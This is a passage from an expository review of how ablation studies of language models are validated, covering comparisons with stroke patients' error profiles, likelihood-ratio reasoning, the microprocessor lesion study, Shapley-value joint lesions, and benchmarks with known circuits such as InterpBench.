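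They propose using people as the outside standard because language models are models of human language. Lesions seem especially suitable, since they provide evidence of what a brain needs, not just what is active in it. Patient data also have an advantage over any measure taken inside the network, because the patients' errors don't depend on anyone's theory of the model and a researcher can't adjust them to fit an attribution.

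Fridriksson and colleagues claim only a match in behaviour between models and patients, and state that this does not imply the same mechanism. But they also want to use matches to check attributions. Suppose other evidence suggests that a model's middle layers carry word meaning. Damage to those layers should then cause mostly semantic errors, and the lesion predicted from those errors should lie in the ventral stream. If the errors correspond to no coherent lesion, Fridriksson and colleagues would doubt the attribution.

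### Which layer corresponds to which region?

No theory specifies which of a model's 40 layers should correspond to which of the study's 24 brain regions. If damage to layer 12 leads to a predicted lesion in the ventral stream, a researcher may call layer 12 the counterpart of the ventral stream, but could have said the same of layer 30 if damage there had given that result. The result can't test a correspondence that was chosen to fit it. Predicting the result in advance, as in the example of the middle layers, avoids this problem.

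Even then, the brain adds little information about the component. The researchers calculate the predicted lesion from the error profile alone:

predicted lesion = f(error profile)

Two components that cause the same errors therefore always get the same predicted lesion. The important finding in the example is that damage to the middle layers causes semantic errors, which a researcher could learn without any brain scans. The patient data show what such errors usually indicate in people, but not whether they indicate the same thing in a model, which the comparison was supposed to establish.

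In people, some kinds of error also indicate more clearly than others which regions are damaged. Fridriksson and colleagues ranked the 24 regions by how strongly damage there was associated with each kind of error, once for picture naming and once for sentence completion. The two rankings correlated at 0.65 for semantic errors, but only 0.21 for invented words and 0.11 for unrelated words. The sentence test had only ten items, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Still, if a model mostly produced unrelated words, the regions matched to its errors would differ depending on the test.

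The regressions also predict damage in one region at a time, so the second step of the argument, that region R performs F, could be wrong because of collateral damage, as described earlier.

### Would errors from any source pass?

The main test compared the predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. Both are estimates of the average lesion of people who make those errors. Neither estimate depends on where the errors came from.

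Suppose that damage to some region depends on the share of semantic errors, s:

damage = 0.1 + 0.5 × s

Suppose someone generates a profile by rolling dice and gets s = 0.4, for which the regression predicts damage of 0.30. The five patients with s closest to 0.4 will also have damage of about 0.30, because the equation describes patients like them. If the average patient has s = 0.1, five random patients will have damage of about 0.15. The random profile would therefore pass the test, even though it didn't come from a language system.

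Fridriksson and colleagues write that the alignment "is not guaranteed by the method". They are right, because a damaged model fails the test if the regressions are poor or if its profile is unlike any patient's, and about a third of the models did fail. But a profile can pass simply by falling within the part of the human range where the regressions work.

An obvious control would be to repeat the analysis with profiles from other sources, such as random numbers in realistic proportions. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a control, and the only comparison is with random groups of five patients. The researchers also used the same patients to fit the final regressions and to supply the matched lesions, which makes agreement even easier to get.

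The regressions include neither age nor the total volume of the lesion. Patients with large strokes tend to make more errors, so part of the match may reflect how severe the damage is rather than where it is. Comparing the matched patients with others who made equally many errors of different kinds would test this. Older people may also recover less from the same lesion, so a small lesion in an old patient could produce the same profile as a larger one in a young patient.

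Yang and colleagues came closer to providing the missing control with their artificial error profiles, although they matched only errors, not lesions. Those profiles also matched many patients, so a close match doesn't have to come from a real damaged model. Even a single randomly chosen damage setting matched 13.4% of patients in at least six of the seven categories.

### Does a match identify a component?

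To support an attribution, a match with a patient should be more likely when the component in question is damaged than when others are. In Yang and colleagues' study, damage to different layers could reproduce the same patient's profile. For the six patients with two settings to compare, the layers were 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 24 apart, so in half of these cases they were in roughly the same part of the network. Many other layers might also fit, since this compares only two settings per patient.

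The choice of units within a layer seemed to matter even less. Restricting the noise to the most selective units left the best setting unchanged for 264 of 278 patients. The researchers conclude that the match depends on the layer, the share of units and the noise level rather than on which units they damage.

That conclusion is too strong, because many of the settings affected most of a layer. For five of the six patients, the setting with the best median added noise to at least half of the units. If noise affects 80% of a layer, a random choice will include about 80% of any selected group, so the random and selected versions damage mostly the same units. A fairer test would add noise to only a small share of the units.

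Wang and colleagues found that targeted damage did more harm than random damage, which is evidence that the choice of components can matter. But they had used patients' transcripts to choose the targets, so the result can't count as independent agreement between patients and ablations.

Another part of their design is more useful for validation. They also zeroed each component separately and ranked the components by how much accuracy fell on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then looked up where the components chosen from the transcripts stood in this ranking:

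percentile = rank in the ablation test / number of components

The percentiles would average about 0.5 if the two methods were unrelated, and close to 0 if both tended to select the same components. The comparison concerns particular components and could show no agreement between the methods. But training on transcripts finds weights that help a model write like a patient, and those weights may not belong to the components whose loss would make it write that way.

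### How many tests are thousands of conditions?

The 1,987 damaged models in Fridriksson and colleagues' naming analysis are far from independent, because they are versions of one model. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then n results contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce 1,987 results to about 20. The predicted lesion beat the random comparison in 67% of cases, or about 13 out of 20, which would happen by chance about 13% of the time. Nobody has reported the real correlation, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how little a p-value below 10⁻²³ may mean here.

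Yang and colleagues used the same model, and their patients overlap with Fridriksson's, so their study adds less than a new model and new patients would. Roll and colleagues have a better basis for generalising, because the contrast between damage to attention and damage to feed-forward parts went in the same direction in all three model families they tested, and for 18 of 20 prompts. Three families are few, but each was trained separately, so their agreement is more informative than agreement across thousands of settings of one model.

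### How much should agreement change the odds?

As with double dissociations, agreement with patients multiplies the odds that an attribution is true by a ratio, which is the probability of agreement if the attribution is true divided by the probability of agreement if it is false. Suppose a researcher gives an attribution even odds, and agreement would occur 60% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so agreement raises the probability of the attribution from 0.5 to 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.545.

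A matched control can give much stronger evidence than agreement with patients. Suppose that ablating the chosen component would harm the task more than ablating nearly all matched components 80% of the time if the attribution is true, and 5% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 16, so a positive result raises the probability that the attribution is true from 0.5 to 16/17, or about 0.94. It would take about 15 independent agreements with patients to raise it as much.

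These numbers are invented, but they help to show why the kind of patient matters. For patients with focal damage who were tested soon after the injury, agreement might occur 60% of the time if the attribution is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Several things can then weaken the evidence:

- Diffuse damage impairs many abilities a little, and so does damage to many different components. Agreement becomes more likely for a false attribution, say 50%.
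- If age causes the errors in half of the comparisons, agreement there says nothing about the damaged region. Suppose it occurs 60% of the time in those cases, whether or not the attribution is true. Agreement for a false attribution then rises to half of 30% plus half of 60%, or 45%.
- If half of the patients have compensated, their remaining errors may no longer reflect what the damaged region did. Suppose a true attribution then does no better than a false one for these patients. Agreement for a true attribution falls to half of 60% plus half of 30%, or 45%.

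| Patients | Agreement if true | Agreement if false | Ratio | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal damage, tested early | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Diffuse damage | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Focal, age causes half of the matches tested | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| Focal, half have compensated | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| All three problems | 57.5% | 55% | 1.05 | 0.51 |

In the last row, agreement gives almost no support for the attribution. Adjusting for age or testing patients earlier would help, but neither would solve the problem that many components can cause the same broad deficit. White matter hyperintensities tend to involve all three problems.

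The ratio can be high if the errors are unusual. Suppose patients with damage in one place fail on a particular set of abstract words but can still read equally difficult concrete ones, and a researcher predicts that ablating a certain component will make a model fail on the same words. If the prediction would succeed only 30% of the time for a true attribution and 2% of the time for a false one, a success would still be strong evidence, with a ratio of 15, almost as high as for the matched control.

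Diffuse damage could also provide such evidence if it impaired one ability much more than another and general decline couldn't explain the difference. But a researcher has to ablate other components to learn that only 2% of them produce the pattern, so the strength of the evidence from patients depends on that control.

### Does matching behaviour imply a matching mechanism?

A more general objection comes from Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They criticise studies that infer from a network's resemblance to human data that the network works like a brain. As they reconstruct it, the reasoning is:

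- If a model's results correlate with human data, the model does what people do.
- This model's results correlate with human data.
- Therefore it does what people do.

The argument is valid, but they deny its first premise and doubt that anyone would defend it explicitly. Researchers can defend the reverse, that a model which does what people do will produce results that correlate with human data. But concluding from the correlation that the model does what people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like reasoning that it must have rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet.

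Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look the same and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. We learn nothing about the gears by studying the chip, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Guest and Martin are mainly concerned with inferences from networks to brains, but there is the same risk in inferring from brains to networks, as we do when we use patient data to validate an ablation.

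One reply is that scientists rarely claim to prove a mechanism by deduction. They look for the best explanation, and evidence can favour an explanation without proving it. Guest and Martin partly accept this, but they note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy, and say that it works only when researchers have good explanations to choose from. They also warn that adding "may" or "probably" doesn't repair an argument whose premises don't hold.

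The clock example shows that agreement can be likely even when the mechanisms differ. This brings the likelihood ratio closer to one, but not always all the way. A wet street is some evidence of rain, and better evidence if nobody has been cleaning it. Guest and Martin's argument therefore refutes the claim that agreement establishes a shared mechanism. To refute the weaker claim that agreement provides some support, they would have to show that it is just as likely without a shared mechanism as with one.

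A second reply is that damage reveals more than normal behaviour does. The two clocks show the same time while they work, but removing a gear from one and a circuit from the other would probably affect them differently. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle demonstrate this with an image-recognition network. They used activity in one of its layers to predict one person's responses in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Two statistical methods predicted the responses about equally well but gave weight to different units.

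They then lesioned the 1% of units with the largest weights under each method and measured the drop in recognition across 1,000 image categories. The drops under the two methods correlated at only 0.149. The worst-affected categories under one method included several, such as trombones, whose images also contained faces, while those under the other included container ships and poles. Matching the brain's normal responses therefore did not determine which units mattered for recognizing which categories.

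This supports Fridriksson and colleagues' decision to compare damage rather than normal performance. But Prince and colleagues' lesions were informative because they compared losses across 1,000 categories, while an error profile reduces a patient's answers to a few proportions. On the ten sentence items, 88 of Fridriksson and colleagues' 410 patients had exactly the same counts as at least one version of the model. In their case study, Prince and colleagues also didn't test which set of losses was closer to those of real patients.

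Researchers can also detect different mechanisms by using information about a system's insides, which *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) describes as a common method. The paper, which applies Guest and Martin's argument to language models, also points out that networks need many orders of magnitude more data than people do, which is a reason to expect their mechanisms to differ. With an ablated component, researchers can examine the computation itself instead of inferring it from the errors alone.

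### What would disagreement show?

Guest and Martin also notice that some researchers conclude that a network works like a brain when it resembles people, but usually conclude that it needs better training when tiny changes to an image make it mistake a panda for a gibbon. If resemblance is evidence for a shared mechanism, failures to resemble people should be evidence against one.

In the example with a ratio of 1.2, agreement occurs 60% of the time if the attribution is true and 50% of the time if it is false. Disagreement therefore has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and lowers the probability that the attribution is true from 0.5 to 0.44. When agreement is only weak evidence for an attribution, disagreement may also be only weak evidence against it. With the abstract words, agreement would have been strong evidence, but disagreement has a ratio of 0.7/0.98 = 0.71 and lowers the probability only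 to 0.42.

Fridriksson and colleagues would go further and conclude that a component "does not implement language processing as it occurs in biological systems" if damage to it causes errors unlike those of any patient. This might be true, but it wouldn't show that the ablation result was wrong. An attribution usually concerns what a component does in the model, and a component can select the next word in a way that no brain does.

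Damaged models rarely make sound-alike errors, so a component that really does select words would fail a test that required its ablation to produce the errors of patients with damaged word selection. Fridriksson and colleagues describe such differences as informative rather than as a limitation of their method. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare models with people. But the comparison can't check an attribution if agreement counts as confirmation and disagreement counts only as an interesting difference.

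In Roll and colleagues' results, patients and models disagreed while the ablations remained consistent. A rule that accepted only differences found in patients would have rejected the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage, which is a repeatable finding about the models. Roll and colleagues instead conclude from the disagreement that the symptoms of aphasia probably depend on how the human brain is organised. If aphasia followed from the structure of language itself, damaged models should show much the same syndromes.

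Even this conclusion depends on the comparison being fair. The models may have differed from the patients because the models always chose the most probable next token, because zeroing weights is a poor imitation of a stroke, or because the patients had time to adapt. Disagreement shows that at least one assumption behind the comparison is false, but further experiments would have to find which one.

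## What can test an ablation-based attribution directly?

A comparison with patients is hard to interpret because nobody knows for certain what either the brain region or the network component does. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an artificial system in which they know in advance which parts perform a function. They damage the system, draw conclusions as they would in a lesion study, and check whether those conclusions are correct.

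### A microprocessor with 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers had reconstructed the chip from photographs so accurately that the simulation could run the original software. Jonas and Kording used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by holding it permanently "on", then checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

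| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.

A lesion study would probably have treated the 1,560 transistors as general support and concentrated on the 186, each of which was necessary for one game but not for the other two. Neuropsychologists look for this kind of selectivity. One transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would even form a double dissociation, so a researcher might conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails without one if its program needs that function, so a fourth game might need the same transistor.

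The experiment correctly showed which games fail without which transistors. But naming a transistor's function after the game that fails without it would be a mistake. Even drawing the first frame takes many different operations, so failing to draw it doesn't show which operation was lost. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers face the same difficulty when they ablate a language model's components and test the model on broad tasks such as answering physics questions.

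The size of the damaged part also matters. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out those with faulty video, finds that the damage overlaps on the video card, and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, though she still doesn't know how the computer works. Unlike a transistor, a video card has one job at the level she is testing.

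### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

Jonas and Kording raise this objection themselves. Brains are noisy, redundant and massively parallel, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Redundancy is especially important for lesions. About 44% of the transistors were essential for all three games, while most animals can lose a single neuron without harm. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can record and change everything in it. They see little reason to expect a method that fails on the chip to do better on a brain.

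This is a good reply to the general objection, but it leaves out a difference between the chip and a brain or trained network. The chip reads each game's program from memory, and Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ only in their programs, so no transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong. Brains and trained networks store much of what they have learned in their connections, so they may really have parts devoted to one task. The chip therefore proves that selective deficits can occur without specialised parts, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens in networks.

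A simulated fly brain is a closer stand-in than the chip. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a model based on a fly's wiring diagram. Researchers silenced simulated neurons to find which ones a behaviour needed, activated others to find which were sufficient for it, and confirmed predictions in living flies. This is good evidence that simulated damage can have the same effects as real damage. However, nobody has a complete list of what a fly's neurons are for, so the model lacks the chip's main advantage.

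### A game-playing network with 19 neurons

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag studied a network small enough to examine completely. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections and plays Space Invaders. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed version of two frames, and six output neurons represent the possible actions. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

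They first silenced every neuron and cut every connection, one at a time. Silencing either of two input neurons, labelled −1 and −9, did the most harm, while silencing neuron 0 made little difference. Yet the most harmful cut was to the loop through which neuron 0 inhibits itself, even though silencing neuron 0 also removed this loop, along with the neuron's ten other connections.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in combination. There are more than two quadrillion combinations of 51 connections, so they sampled 1,000 random orderings for neurons and for connections, which gave about 70,000 different lesions. They used these to estimate each part's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across combinations. Neuron 0 was now the most important neuron and its loop the most important connection. The connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting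 it alone had changed little.

The wiring explains these results. Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and the loop keeps it from winning:

| Connection from −4 to 0 | Loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | plays |
| intact | cut | mostly does nothing |
| cut | intact | plays |
| cut | cut | plays |

If playing counts as 1 and doing nothing as 0, we can calculate the Shapley values for these two connections alone. Adding the loop after the other connection raises performance from 0 to 1, and adding it first changes nothing, so its average effect is ½. Adding the connection from −4 first lowers performance from 1 to 0, and adding it second changes nothing, so its average effect is −½. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the full network.

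Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which a second lesion undoes the harm of the first, the Sprague effect, and first described it in cats. Removing one part at a time cannot reveal it. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking, which is fair if the ranking is meant to cover how parts behave in combination. But the single lesions did correctly show that losing the connection from −4 doesn't harm the intact network. The connection's negative Shapley value comes from networks that have already lost other parts. The Shapley values also didn't explain the mechanism. To find it, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look up what neuron 0 does and record the network's activity with the loop cut.

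In one check, they measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that disturbed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the disturbance had no association with the Shapley values. Because the disturbance and the drop in score both came from single lesions, checking one against the other couldn't reveal what single lesions miss. Activity can mislead in other ways too, as Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*.

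### The cost of removing parts together

Sampling makes joint ablation possible in much larger models. A random sample of p orderings estimates a Shapley value with a standard error of

standard error = s / √p

where s is the standard deviation of the part's contribution from one ordering to another. If s is 3 percentage points, 1,000 orderings give an error of about 0.1 points, however many combinations exist. Halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

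The computation required still grows with the number of parts, because each ordering removes them one by one. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. A thousand orderings required up to 256,000 damaged versions of the model and took just under nine days on one graphics processor. At the same speed, a million neurons would take almost a century. Researchers therefore must group neurons into larger parts, which can hide differences within a group, or start with a few candidates. Ten attention heads have only 1,024 combinations, and a researcher could test every one.

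Dixit and colleagues found one expert in the first layer whose removal reduced average accuracy by 16% from its normal 87.8%. Removing all seven other experts in that layer made no significant difference. On a set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic reduced accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero.

That last result also suggests a weakness of the method. More than 128 experts are missing in about half of the steps in a random ordering, so many steps probably compare two models that can't do the task at all. The estimates then depend on the minority of steps in which the model still works.

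### Networks with a known mechanism

Another approach is to build a network with a known mechanism. The compiler described in *Tracr* (2023) translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out each step. But the compiled networks have mostly zero weights and look very different from trained ones. The developers also expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

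Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to follow the compiled programs. Their collection has 86 models. Training rewards three things:

- The network gives the right output.
- If a component in the circuit receives its value from another input, the output changes as it would in the program.
- If a component outside the circuit receives its value from another input, the output does not change.

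An invented example shows why the last requirement matters. Suppose a program computes 3x + 2, and component A is supposed to compute the whole answer. The trained network might have A output 3x + 2 while B outputs x and C outputs −x. The total is always right, and swapping A's value has the expected effect. But if x is 1 and B receives its value from an input where x is 2, the total changes from 5 to 6. B therefore affects the answer even though it is outside the circuit, which the last requirement penalises.

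These networks provide a direct test of the substitute values used in ablation. Replacing a component's output with its value on another input, or with its mean, had an effect only when the component was in the circuit, but replacing outputs with zeros also had effects for components outside the circuit. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The training allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the running sum, and zero ablation would remove that constant.

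The networks can also test automatic searches for circuits. One method, ACDC, goes through the connections between components, replaces the signal on each with one from another input, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran it on 16 networks. The median chance that a true connection ranked above a false one was 97.9%. But when ACDC could keep no more connections than the true circuit had, a median of only 71% of those it kept were correct, and it found only 56% of the true ones.

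The two results are compatible because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections. Suppose a network has 300 connections, of which 17 are true. If 2% of the 283 false connections outrank a typical true one, about six false connections could be ranked in the top 17. An attribution based on such a search could easily name the wrong connection even though the method's overall score is excellent.

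Tan and colleagues also point out that a circuit can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the true connections. This is a problem for tests on ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a benchmark that includes such models. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark scores circuits by how well they preserve behaviour. In the shared task, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. These improvements are useful, but they don't prove that the model uses these circuits.

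### Does success carry over to ordinary models?

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found that their networks' weights were much closer than Tracr's to those of ordinary trained networks. Still, each network is very small and does only one task. The researchers regard the collection as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it won't work on the largest models, though a method that succeeds on it may still fail on them.

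Even a method's failure may not carry over to ordinary models, because some methods rely on gradients, which the special training made very small. This may be why several of those methods did worse than ACDC. Successes may not carry over either, because self-repair makes single ablations misleading in ordinary models, and the special training works against self-repair by penalising any component that offsets a change to the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same general concern about synthetic benchmarks. It adds that no single combination of method and measure recovers the whole circuit that researchers have described for sentences like the one about Mary and John.

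Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, came closer to ordinary models by planting something known inside four of them, with up to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added units with the output

output = the larger of 0 and (u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of the test prompts. The units are therefore silent on all these prompts, but an intervention can switch them on. By turning them off again, Liu and Chen could tell whether an intervention had worked only because of them.

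Researchers tested methods that swap values between inputs, including one that searches for the most effective direction to swap. In three of four designs, 81% to 100% of this search's successes came mainly from planted pathways when a model had to choose between "he" and "she". Checking whether the altered state looked normal didn't help, because the misleading successes tended to look more normal than the genuine ones. A better check kept later neurons within their usual ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. It worked well for the same three designs but often failed for the fourth, in which every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

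In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. This is reassuring, but the check would have missed nearly all cases like the fourth design. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search also produced some suspicious results when Liu and Chen kept it from using the directions the model mainly uses. They didn't test removal, so zero ablation could still activate such pathways more often than swaps do.

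### Testing lesion maps on damaged networks

Researchers can also use known networks to test the methods of neuropsychology. Pombo and colleagues tested their lesion maps on 16 invented sets of brain regions. Their simulated deficits followed a rule that the researchers chose, whereas a damaged network would produce its own deficits. Nobody appears to have tried this with diffuse damage that increases with age. An experiment could go as follows:

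1. Train networks with the same layout to do several tasks, each with a known circuit. Give one task a backup, and leave some components out of every circuit.
2. Ablate every component and every pair in the undamaged networks to confirm the circuits.
3. Create 2,000 simulated patients aged 50 to 90. Change each weight w to (1 − d) × w, where d is the damage to its component. Calculate d as vulnerability × severity + individual variation, keep it between 0 and 1, and let severity rise with age.
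4. Lower scores with age by a separate route, for example by adding noise to the inputs.
5. Retrain half of the damaged networks for a while with the damaged weights fixed, to imitate compensation.
6. Give an analyst only the damage, the ages and the test scores. The analyst then applies univariate and multivariate maps, with and without adjustment for age and total damage.
7. Count how many of the marked components belong to the right circuit, and how many members of that circuit the maps missed.

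The researchers should start with focal damage in random places and add each complication separately. They should also run a version in which they record the damage without applying it, so that every component a map marks is a false positive. They could test Fridriksson and colleagues' regressions from errors to lesions in the same way, using error profiles instead of scores.

| Result | What it would mean |
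|---|---|
| The maps find the circuits under all conditions | Diffuse, age-linked damage need not prevent lesion inference, and maps from patients deserve more trust |
| They work for focal damage but not for diffuse damage | The pattern of damage is the obstacle, so similar maps from patients are weak evidence about function |
| They mark components when the damage is harmless | The method mistakes the effects of age for those of damage, and the adjustments can be compared by how many false positives remain |
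| They fail only after retraining | Compensation hides the original function or makes it appear elsewhere |
| They fail even for random focal damage | The method can't recover this kind of circuit, or the networks don't contain the intended one, which the ablations in step 2 should reveal |

A failure would be more informative than a success because the task is easier than mapping a real brain. The analyst knows the exact damage to every component, and all the networks have the same layout. A success could also depend on the chosen numbers. If severity hardly varies with age, for example, almost any method will separate the two. The researchers would therefore need to estimate the link between damage and age, and the correlations between damaged parts, from real groups of patients and repeat the experiment across the range of values they find.
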